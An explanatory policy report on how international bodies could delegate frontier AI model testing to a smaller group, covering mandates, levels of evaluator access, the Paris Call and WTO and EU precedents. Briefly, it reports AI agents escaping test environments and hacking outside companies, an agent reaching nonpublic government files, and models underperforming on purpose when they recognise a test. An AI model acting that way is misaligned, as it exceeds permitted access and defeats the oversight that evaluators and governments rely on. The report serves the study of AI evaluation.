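# Entrusting frontier AI evaluation to a group of states or laboratories on behalf of a wider international body

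## Frontier AI evaluation and the international bodies that could commission it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers and a small number of government institutes evaluate them with structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A large international organisation, network or conference of states may want such tests but lack the staff, access or internal agreement to run them. This wider body could entrust the work to a smaller group of states, laboratories or companies. The decision to do so, called the mandate, would set the group's task, powers and limits. It would also give the group a duty to report to the wider body what it did and found, at set times and after set events, and give the wider body a power of recall, which is the power to change, suspend or end the arrangement.

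Entrusting evaluation to a few states or laboratories has some appeal because few places have the ability to test frontier models, while the risks extend beyond them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from a UN scientific panel showing that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, so these shares somewhat overstate how concentrated the ability to test is. But most frontier developers are in the same two countries, and the state whose law governs a developer has the first say over who may examine its models.

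Other countries are affected anyway. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an agent from the American company OpenAI had reached nonpublic files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, though a government review later found that it had accessed no sensitive personal data. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* discusses this alongside a June order from the US government requiring Anthropic, another American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

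Suppose a body of 30 states wants the next generation of models tested for their usefulness in cyberattacks. Ten have institutes with the staff and secure computers to do it. The other 20 have at most a few officials each. The 30 could found a joint laboratory, which would take years and still need the companies' cooperation. They could instead accept what the developers publish about their own products, or entrust the testing to the ten. If they entrusted it to the ten, the other 20 would be non-participants, along with any states, companies and people outside the body whom the group's work affects.

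### From a risk to a score

Evaluators begin by choosing a risk and working out how it could turn into harm. If the worry is that a model will let people with little training break into hospital networks, the steps might be finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it, and moving around the network unnoticed. Some evaluators write these steps down and call them a risk model. Specialists have not settled whether every test needs one. Public institutes that held discussions in San Diego in 2025 agreed only that evaluators must specify what they are testing for before they build anything, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

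Evaluators then design the tasks. For the hospital case, they might build practice networks with planted flaws and hide a string of characters in each that the model can obtain only by breaking in. This makes scoring automatic, but few risks can be checked this cleanly. In biology, nobody wants the model to complete the real task, so evaluators instead use expert-written questions or compare novices who have the model's help with novices who do not, and they need people to grade the answers.

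When the model is run, the evaluators' choices can change the result a great deal. They decide what instructions and tools the model gets, how long it may work and how many times it may try. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a given network on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A real attacker would be unlikely to stop after one attempt. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and two competent teams that put different effort into it can report very different scores for the same model. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the first joint guidance from the public institutes, much of which covers the settings under which the model produces its answers, the scoring criteria, repeated rounds of elicitation, and logs that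 let someone else trace what happened.

A score still needs interpreting. If a model solves 30 of 50 tasks, its success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. Suppose governments had set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers agreed action, at 50%. They could not tell from this test whether the model had passed it. Even a model that solves none of the 50 tasks could still succeed on up to about 6% of similar tasks. These margins account only for chance in which tasks were chosen, not for the larger doubt about whether a practice network resembles a hospital's. Evaluators also have to read the transcripts, since a model may fail because a tool broke, or succeed because it found the answer online.

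The most useful suggestion for a body that commissions tests from others probably comes from staff at France's evaluation institute. They advise evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. In the 30-state case, only the 30 states can answer these questions, and they would have to do so before the ten start work.

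Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Anthropic and Meta also reported break-ins by their own models during tests. Whoever commissions an evaluation therefore has to ask how the evaluators will contain the model, as well as how they will score it.

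### What each level of access can show

What evaluators can conclude about a model depends on how much access the developer gives them. At the lowest level of access, they use the same website or programming interface as customers. If the model helps them plan an attack, that finding is solid, because a customer could have got the same help. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because evaluators can't tell whether the model lacks the skill, has it but declines to use it, or gave an answer that a separate filter blocked. At this level, they can judge the product as it is at the time of testing, including how well its safeguards resist attempts to get round them, but they can conclude little about the underlying model.

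To measure a model's underlying ability, evaluators need a version without safeguards, meaning one that the developer has not trained to refuse and that runs with the filters off. If this version fails a task, the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, because refusal cannot explain it. The results also bear on the worst cases, in which somebody gets past the safeguards or steals the model, but they do not show how safe the finished product is. Evaluators must still rely on the developer's word that their version is as capable as the one on sale, and a model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose.

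To reduce those doubts, evaluators need internal access, both to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and to the company's records. With the weights, they can train the model further on a task to see whether a missing skill appears, or examine its internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. They can check the records to see whether test questions leaked into the training data and which version the company released. Even this will not prove that a dangerous ability is absent, because methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect. Developers also have most reason to refuse this kind of access, because keeping copies of the weights in ten government laboratories would create ten more places from which they could be stolen. Evaluators could instead examine the model where the developer keeps it. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic's chief executive,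 Dario Amodei, has proposed giving evaluators access like that of employees.

The timing of access also matters, because an evaluator who sees a model only after its release can warn people but cannot delay it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no evaluative purpose for this access beyond deciding which models it covers, and they find it unclear whether the framework will connect with the center's agreements. Early access for one government could be awkward for an entrusted group of ten, because one member might have had weeks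 with a model that the other nine have never seen.

### Bodies that could give the mandate

Several existing bodies could in principle act as the wider body. At the start of December 2026 their formal position was roughly this:

| Body | Members | Budget and testing staff | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) | Nine countries and the EU | No published budget of its own; testers work for the members' institutes | None |
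| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | UN support; no testers | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | UN support for meetings; no testers | None |
| G7 | Seven states, with the EU taking part | No standing budget or testers | None; political declarations only |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | No standing budget or testers | None; political declarations only |
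| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it | Council of Europe support; no testers | Binding on its parties once in force |

Only the Network has people who test models, and they answer to their own governments. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Leaders agreed to form it at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government said then that members would share information about models and their risks, and would monitor specific "AI harms and safety incidents". The Network took its current name in December 2025, with a narrower focus on the science of measurement. Members have tested some models jointly, but the Network mostly works on methods, producing agreed principles, guidance for outside evaluators, and papers on open questions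 such as how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone.

The Network has ten members, nearly all of them wealthy, and employs testers, so it looks more like a group that a wider body would entrust with evaluation than like the wider body itself.

The UN has the opposite profile. Its Scientific Panel draws its 40 experts from all five UN regions, but the General Assembly asked it to assess existing research, not to produce test results. When its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the first report in July 2026, they deliberately made no policy recommendations, saying that these would politicise the evidence. The Global Dialogue, which first met that month in Geneva, is the only forum on AI where every UN member has a seat. But participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Panel has a three-year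 remit, while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly extends that mandate, a testing group that the Dialogue appointed in May would lose the body it reports to before finishing a second round of tests.

G7 and G20 leaders can act faster because neither group has a charter to amend, but they can drop a subject just as fast when the presidency passes to the next country. In May 2026, for example, G7 members updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which companies use to voluntarily describe how they manage AI risks. In June, the leaders met at Évian, had lunch with the heads of several AI companies, and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the process. An advantage of the G20 is that it includes China and India. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends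 to put AI at the top of the agenda, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only one of the six with legal force. It opened for signature in September 2024, including to states outside Europe, and its parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to those three values. But it covers little frontier testing, because parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it largely leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, including unreleased models. Its conference of parties can exchange information and make recommendations. Although it wasn't designed for this, the conference could perhaps ask some of the parties to test models on behalf of the rest.

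Another candidate is the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative now forming in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish it. Chinese officials present it mainly as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the United Nations in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries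 in all regions have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". It also calls on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The second demand comes closest to delegated testing. A country without an institute of its own could get trusted evaluation only if someone else carried it out, and the signatories do not say who would do this, who would decide whether an evaluator is qualified, or who would settle disputes over how much access is enough. The third demand is weaker than some headlines suggested, since "explore creating" commits a government to very little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) makes the same point about the initiative as a whole, noting that the signatories created no agency, set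 no thresholds and introduced no compulsory testing. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless welcomed the initiative the same day and repeated its request to member states.

Counts of the signatory countries differ. The launch page lists 22 names, including Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission and both the president and the prime minister of Finland, so 20 countries signed. The Straits Times also counted 20. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21, perhaps by counting Finland twice.

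Which states did not sign matters more than the exact number of signatories. The Network's members split evenly. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed, while the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea did not. China and India did not sign either. A body made up of the signatories would therefore start without the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and without several of the institutes it would most want to call on.

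### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, and this time the companies signed as well. The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Their first commitment is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods.

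France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and China did not sign. The leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone attended the meeting, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but their governments did not sign. Burnham still offered the expertise of Britain's institute, while Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

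The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, drawing on the French presidency's communiqué, gives the fullest account of the practical arrangements. Evaluations are to focus on loss of control over AI systems and on malicious use, especially in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a shared public repository. Developers committed to giving qualified independent experts access to their models and to building mechanisms for shutting the models down. The signatories plan to draw on existing mechanisms and the Network's work for the evaluations.

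That last choice is sensible because the Network has the testers, but its membership overlaps little with the signatories. Of the six signatory countries, only France and Canada are direct members. Finland and the Netherlands are represented through the EU. Norway and Bahrain have no seat, so they would rely on institutes over which they have no say. Most of the Network's members have not signed the Call and have no obligations to its signatories. The repository would usefully let outsiders read results, but whoever holds a result would presumably also decide whether it is sensitive. Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the communiqué. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and the signatories did not agree on any shared limits to risk.

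### Where things stood in December 2026

The United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake, have been dealing with each other separately. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents, and planned an AI dialogue for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports that Trump put limits on the channel, saying that the United States was ahead and "I'm not looking to open it up." Such a channel may help in a crisis, when one government needs to know quickly what the other's systems are doing, but it lets neither government examine the other's models, and third countries have no part in it.

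At the UN on 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a framework convention on AI safeguards that would start with cross-border incident reporting and scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. The Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December to build support for the Dialogue's session in May. According to Biometric Update, a convention would still have to settle whether one jurisdiction would recognise another's evaluations and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers.

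As of early December 2026, none of these bodies or coalitions has entrusted frontier model testing to a subgroup that must report back and can lose the task. The Paris signatories have come closest, with a named set of institutes and a place to put results. But they have not given the Network a mandate, so they have none to withdraw if its work disappoints them, and they cannot require it to report.

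## When a group acts for a wider body and when it acts for itself

Ten states with good testing institutes can test frontier models without being asked and send the results to 20 other states as a courtesy. The same institutes could run the same tests under a mandate from all 30. The other 20 could then demand an explanation, rather than only complain, if the ten missed a dangerous ability or kept a bad result to themselves.

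### Four conditions

A group acts for a wider body when that body has decided, under its own rules, to entrust the group with a particular task, the group has accepted the task and reports back on it, and the wider body can withdraw the mandate. In practice, an arrangement may meet some of these conditions only partly, but each protects the wider body from a different failure.

Without a decision by the 30, the ten decide what to test. They might test whether models help with cyberattacks, because their own security services worry about those, and never check whether the safeguards work in Swahili or Arabic, which several of the other 20 would have put first. The ten could still describe the work as a service to everyone, even though the 30 had not agreed to that description.

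A mandate needs the institutes' acceptance, because they answer to their own governments and most of the bodies that might give a mandate have no power to bind anybody. If the 30 vote to name ten institutes and three decline, the 30 have seven testers. By accepting, those seven take on burdens and duties they could have avoided, such as a deadline or a promise to test a model made by a company at home.

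If the group has no duty to report, the 20 can't tell whether it tested thoroughly, superficially or not at all. Voluntary publication only partly solves this, because the group can withhold a result that embarrasses one of its members. If it has a reporting date, it has to explain any failure to publish.

The power of recall matters most once the reports arrive. Suppose the ten turn out to have tested a version of the model that the developer never released. If the 30 hold a power of recall, they can insist on a retest, replace the institute responsible or give the task to somebody else. Otherwise they can only disregard the reports. Even a formal power of recall is useless if the 30 take every decision by consensus and the ten are among them, because any one of the ten can block the group's removal.

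### What the word "delegation" covers

In *The Concept of International Delegation* (2008), the law professor Curtis Bradley and the political scientist Judith Kelley define international delegation as a grant of authority by two or more states to an international body or agent to make decisions or take actions. Their widely used definition covers research, advice and monitoring, so a testing mandate could qualify even if its results were not binding.

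Other parts of the definition fit less well. Ten national institutes, or a private laboratory, are not obviously an international body, although the word "agent" can be stretched to cover them. The definition also omits reporting and recall. States that set up a court whose judges they cannot remove have still delegated, and Bradley and Kelley treat the judges' security of tenure as a question of the court's independence. The definition leaves out too much for frontier testing, because a group of ten that nobody can remove is close to being a new authority in its own right.

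The phrase "grant of authority" is also a problem because most of the 30 states have no authority over a model that an American company keeps on American computers, and so cannot grant any. They can give the ten standing to speak for them, so that a finding by the ten counts as the finding that the 30 asked for. Whether the ten get to examine the model still depends on the developer and the host state.

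### Arrangements that resemble it

If the ten agree only among themselves to test models and pool their findings, they are a club. Clubs are quick to set up, their members may trust one another with secrets they would not share with 30 governments, and outsiders may well benefit from their work. But the outsiders had no part in choosing the task and have no claim on the results.

Under mutual recognition, a state accepts somebody else's test result. France might accept a Japanese institute's test as good enough for its own purposes, which would spare the developer a second test. The institute would still have run the test on Japan's behalf.

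A contract with a supplier is harder to distinguish from entrustment because it can meet all four conditions: the body decides to buy, and the supplier agrees, delivers a report, and can lose the business. The difference is how much judgement the body hands over. If the 30 design a test of 50 tasks and pay a company to run it, they have bought a service. If they ask the company to choose the tasks and decide whether a model has passed a capability threshold, and then treat its answer as their own, they have entrusted it with that judgement, even if the legal document is an ordinary contract.

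A permanent agency would do the testing with its own employees. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has its own staff and budget and was established by treaty. An equivalent for AI would depend less on the goodwill of ten governments, but it would take longer to create and be harder to end. The 30 could let a two-year mandate lapse, whereas closing an agency would mean dismissing its staff and ending a treaty.

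The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl described another possibility, orchestration, in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). An organisation enlists willing intermediaries and supports them with money, ideas or endorsement so that they influence the actors it wants to reach. The UN Environment Programme, for instance, could not order companies to disclose their environmental record, so it supported the Global Reporting Initiative, a private body that wrote disclosure standards for companies to adopt. Delegation also works through an intermediary, but there the organisation has authority over it. An orchestrator lacks that authority, so the intermediary can carry on even if the orchestrator withdraws its support.

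Most existing AI bodies could start orchestrating now. The UN's Global Dialogue, for example, could endorse the Network's testing methods, invite its members to present results and ask donors to pay for tests in neglected languages. This would become a mandate only if the testers agreed to report on set dates and to stop acting in the Dialogue's name when told to. That agreement would also be voluntary, so orchestration may be the most realistic way for a weak body to work towards a mandate.

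### Plurilateral agreements at the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have argued for almost a decade over whether some of them may make rules within the organisation without the consent of the rest. WTO law provides for plurilateral agreements, which bind only the members that accept them, although the whole organisation provides the framework for running them. These agreements belong in Annex 4 of the Marrakesh Agreement, the WTO's founding treaty. The parties to an agreement must ask the ministerial conference to add it to the annex, which the conference can do "exclusively by consensus". Any member can therefore block the addition by formally objecting, even if it never intended to join the agreement.

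Under Article 44 of the EU Treaty, the Union's Council can entrust a mission to a willing group of member states. Groups at the WTO have instead chosen their own task and asked for a place in the WTO's rules afterwards. In December 2017, 70 members began work on an agreement to make official procedures simpler and clearer for foreign investors. They finished the text in November 2023, and by February 2026 the group had grown to 128 of the WTO's 166 members, according to Jose's *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement*. Other groups worked on electronic commerce and the regulation of services.

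India and South Africa's *The Legal Status of 'Joint Statement Initiatives' and Their Negotiated Outcomes* (2021) sets out the main objection. The two governments accepted that any group of WTO members may discuss anything informally, and India repeated in its *Statement by India* (2021) that it did not question this right. But they argued that if a group negotiates rules and wants them to become WTO rules, it has to follow the treaty's procedures for amendments or for Annex 4.

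Some of the groups' supporters had suggested getting round this by having each participant write the new rules into its own schedule, the list of commitments that every WTO member keeps, and extend the benefits to all members. Changing a schedule requires no consensus. India and South Africa answered that schedules record a member's individual commitments, so the procedure for changing them cannot be used to create general rules. Supporters also pointed to telecommunications rules that entered the system through schedules in the 1990s. But the whole membership had authorised those negotiations in advance and agreed that the results would go into schedules, which it had not done for the new groups.

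The two governments also feared the precedent. If one group could bring in a subject without consensus, so could any other, and each would draw on the organisation's limited staff and money. Members who disliked a subject would have to either join talks they had never wanted or stay out while others wrote the rules.

The first replies largely avoided the legal question. *JSIs lack legal status, fragments WTO* (Kanth, 2021) reports that the EU's representative told a meeting in May 2021 that the groups' benefits mattered more than their legal form. Supporters have since made better arguments, which Jose summarises: members have concluded plurilateral deals before without an explicit mandate from everyone, the full membership has been deadlocked for years, and many of the participants are developing countries, whom the objectors say they want to protect. Agreement on procedure has also grown.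 *Are We One Step Away from a Ministerial Decision*, a guest post on the IELP Blog in March 2026, says it is widely accepted that a group may propose its own agreement for Annex 4, provided that consensus follows.

On the wording of the treaty, India and South Africa have the stronger case, because "exclusively by consensus" is hard to read as anything weaker. That wording let India block the investment agreement alone at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, on 28 March 2026, as reported in *India blocks IFDA at MC14* (Kanth, 2026). South Africa had announced the previous December that it would stop blocking the agreement, and Türkiye had also dropped its objection. *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (Sauvant and Aggarwal, 2026) counts 131 members in support, 94 of them developing countries.

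In February 2025 and again that December, the electronic commerce group asked the WTO's General Council, which runs the organisation between conferences, to add its agreement to Annex 4. When both requests failed, the participants drew up interim arrangements to apply the agreement among themselves, according to their statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That might have taken the dispute outside the WTO, but the director-general agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives each state's formal acceptance. Kanth (2026) reported in *India confronts DG & ECA participants ahead of crucial GC meet* that India challenged both the 66 participants and the director-general over this in July. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) records that other members soon raised questions too, while Singapore and China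 defended the arrangements.

Members are now discussing whether to change the rule. Some proposals would attach consequences to an objection, or let a plurilateral agreement into Annex 4 without every member's consent. According to the South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026), the African Group, the least developed countries and India are among those who hold that the treaty's consensus requirement has no exceptions. But India has softened its position a little. In September it proposed discussing common safeguards for plurilateral agreements, under which a member that stays out should not lose rights or influence over the WTO's work (The Indian Express, *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal*, 2026).

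Even a plurilateral agreement that reached Annex 4 would not be entrusted work. Although the committees that run such agreements must keep the General Council regularly informed, the participants wrote their own task. The membership can refuse to add an agreement to the annex, but the ministerial conference can remove one only when its parties ask.

The dispute shows why decision rules matter for a body of 30 states that wants models tested. If the mandate needs consensus, one state can block it, perhaps the one whose company makes the models. If the ten then go ahead alone, they should not use the body's name or its officials, because that turned a private arrangement among e-commerce participants into a constitutional quarrel.

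### Three AI cases

States have already shared out some work on frontier AI. Measured against the four conditions, the results are uneven:

| Condition | International AI Safety Report | Joint test in several languages | Paris Call repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wider body decides to entrust a task | Largely met | Not met | Not met |
| The group accepts it | Met | Members volunteered, but for a shared project | Not met |
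| The group reports back | Met in practice | Partly met | Planned, with no date |
| The wider body can recall the mandate | Barely met | Not met | Not met |

The International AI Safety Report is the closest example of a group acting for a wider body. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the governments present agreed to support an independent review of the science on advanced AI. Britain, as host, asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it and provided the secretariat, which sits in its AI Security Institute. About 30 countries, together with the UN, the EU and the OECD, named representatives to an advisory panel, but Bengio and the other writers had the final say on the content. They delivered an interim version before the Seoul summit in May 2024 and full editions before the summits in Paris in February 2025 and India in February 2026.

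A wide group of states asked for a piece of work, and a much smaller group accepted it and delivered it on time. The decision was not entirely collective, because Britain chose the chair. The weak point is recall. Each summit has had a different host and guest list, so the gathering that commissioned the report no longer exists in the same form, and it left no procedure for replacing the chair or ending the work. Britain could probably do more to end the work by closing the secretariat than the other governments could by voting. The writers also assess published research and don't test models, so they have never needed a developer to give them access to an unreleased system. The case shows that governments will accept a shared scientific judgement from a small group, but not whether such a group could get that access, which is the hardest part of delegated testing.

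Members of the Network have tested models together. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one exercise in which they examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages and tried to develop a common way of testing this. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, and all the other members except the United States contributed.

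Nine of the ten members took part, so the group had almost no one else to act for. The Network was also hardly an organised body that could give the group a task. Shortly before its first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, noted that it had no formal procedures for making decisions and was more a gathering of institutions than an institution. It has since become somewhat more organised, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator in December 2025. But members still represent their own governments. The American standards agency NIST (2026), which houses the US testing centre, wrote in February that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. The members published what they learned from the language test, which helps everyone, but they were acting for themselves, since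 outsiders could not demand the findings or ask for another round.

The Paris Call looks more promising at first, partly because it has wider support than early reports suggested. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), released the next day, lists nine signatory states instead of six, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration remains open to new signatures, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, which may account for the difference. If the Dutch list is right, four direct members of the Network have signed: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom.

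The commitment is looser than the word "repository" suggests. The signatories promise results only from "our evaluations", meaning their own, and say that the collection "could" include testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests, but they name nobody to run it. They "recognize the role" that the Network and similar groups can play in making methods and results easier to compare, but do not ask the Network to do anything. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, made a related criticism in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* He supports the contents of the declaration but sees nobody assigned to follow them up.

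The wider body could also include the companies under test, because the text's "we" covers the developers that signed it. If all the signatories together gave the Network a mandate, these companies would be among those commissioning the tests and, presumably, among those who could end them. The governments could avoid this by giving the mandate on their own and treating the companies' signatures as a promise to cooperate.

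### Proposals that come close

Two published proposals would supply some of what these cases lack. Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested dividing the Network's members into tiers. Core members, which would be countries with established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. Associate members, whose governments have only begun to work on AI safety, would join working groups and see selected material but would not vote. Companies, universities, international organisations and other countries could be observers. The states with the most developed institutes, probably the United States and the United Kingdom, would hold permanent places in a small secretariat, and one to three other core members would rotate through it.

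This would sort members by their ability to test, much as the invented body of 30 does. The paper notes a practical advantage, which is that sharing results can keep all the institutes informed even when only some have access to the models. But only the core members, who do the testing, would vote. Associate members could neither set the core's task nor take it away, so the core would be accountable mainly to itself. With a small change, associates could vote on what to test and whether to renew the work, while the core kept control of methods and dangerous details. That would bring the scheme much closer to delegation. The paper's idea of project groups with a fixed lifetime would also help, because a group would have to ask for more time when its term ended.

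By contrast, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) start with the widest body available, the UN. Their January paper for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, recommends that the UN's Global Dialogue produce a roadmap with six annexes. The first would be a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, which the UN's scientific panel and national regulators would develop together. It would contain a common approach to testing, shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements. Negotiators would send the roadmap to the General Assembly, where every member state could vote on it.

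A vote there would give a testing mandate broader consent than any other forum could. However, the framework covers how to test and leaves open who does the testing, so it names nobody who could accept a task, report on it or have it withdrawn. Camelli and de Mooij also have the scientific panel define evaluation protocols, which goes beyond the review of existing research that the General Assembly requested. Their plan ends in a negotiated text, although they acknowledge that states created the Dialogue as a forum that does not negotiate, with no new money from the UN's regular budget. They allow 24 months for the whole process, which would run past the Dialogue's last scheduled session in May 2027 even if counted from its creation in August 2025.

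## The legal mandate

A body cannot delegate a power it does not have. If a body's 30 member states have no right to examine a developer's unreleased model, their vote cannot give that right to ten of them. But a body can delegate a legal power that it lacks the means to use. The UN Security Council has no army, but the UN Charter gives it the power to use force, so it can entrust that power to states that have soldiers. Similarly, a body without testers can entrust testing to others if it has the legal power the tests require.

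An evaluation body needs almost no legal mandate to test a model through the interface that customers use. Anybody can do this within the developer's terms of service, so the body needs little more than a budget. The legal difficulty starts when evaluators need deeper or earlier access than customers get, because somebody then has to persuade or compel the developer to grant it.

### Who has the power to test

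The UN General Assembly can make recommendations, commission studies, create new bodies and decide how the UN spends its money. It used these powers to create the Scientific Panel, and it could also ask and pay ten institutes to test models. But its resolutions do not bind states on matters outside the running of the UN itself, and they do not bind companies, so a developer could refuse to let the institutes test its models without breaking any law.

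The Security Council can go further, because UN members must carry out its decisions. According to Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, the Council's decisions can bind states even when it does not use Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. The Council could perhaps find that a particular model threatens international peace, and then order states to have it tested.

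A standing order to test every frontier model would be harder to defend. The Council has imposed general duties on all states before, notably in Resolution 1373 on terrorism and Resolution 1540 on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, argues that these precedents do not make the Council a legislature. Even if they did, either the United States or China could veto the order. The order would also be addressed to states, so governments would have to make their companies comply.

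The Network has no power over developers that it could delegate. Each of its institutes may examine only what its own country's law and its own agreements with companies allow. If OpenAI gives the American testing centre a model under their agreement, a decision by the Network does not entitle the Japanese institute to examine it.

The EU is the only one of the four with a law made for this purpose. The EU AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and it lets the European Commission demand access to the model. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) described the EU as the only jurisdiction at the time with the power to mandate evaluations of such models. The EU's treaties also provide for entrusting a task to some of its members, although the drafters had military tasks in mind.

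### Article 44, clause by clause

Article 44 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* is short but covers most of what a mandate for testing AI models would need. The EU could not use it for such testing, because it is part of the Union's security and defence policy and applies to military and civilian missions such as evacuations and peacekeeping.

The Council, made up of ministers from all the member states, may entrust a task to a group of states that are willing and "have the necessary capability". It does so within an earlier decision that sets the mission's objectives, scope and general conditions. *In groups we trust* (2014), a brief by Thierry Tardy for the EU's security research institute, the EUISS, explains that the Council must decide unanimously and that a "group" means at least two states. The treaty does not provide for anyone to check the group's capability.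 *Article 44 of the Treaty on European Union* (de Langlois and Ara, 2015), a research note for the French defence ministry, points out that the EU has no certification process like NATO's, so the volunteers alone judge whether they are capable.

The group's members then agree among themselves how to manage the mission, in association with the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief. Commentators disagree about how much freedom this gives them. Tardy expects the Political and Security Committee, made up of the member states' ambassadors, to keep political control, and suggests that governments could ask for monthly briefings. De Langlois and Ara would let the group choose its commanders and write its own operational plans, which the Council could discuss but not veto, and the committee would step in only over a manifest error. For AI testing, De Langlois and Ara's approach seems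 better for choosing methods, since 30 governments cannot usefully vote on how many attempts a model should get at each task, but it would be a poor way to decide which risks to test for.

The participating states must also keep the Council regularly informed, on their own initiative or when another member state asks. This lets a single government outside the group demand an update without winning a vote.

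Finally, the group must inform the Council immediately if completing the task would have "major consequences" or would require a change to its objective, scope or conditions. The Council then takes the necessary decisions, so the group cannot enlarge its own task. Suppose ten institutes were testing a model for cyberattacks and found signs that it could help someone make a pathogen. Under a rule like this, they would have to go back to the 30 before starting biology tests.

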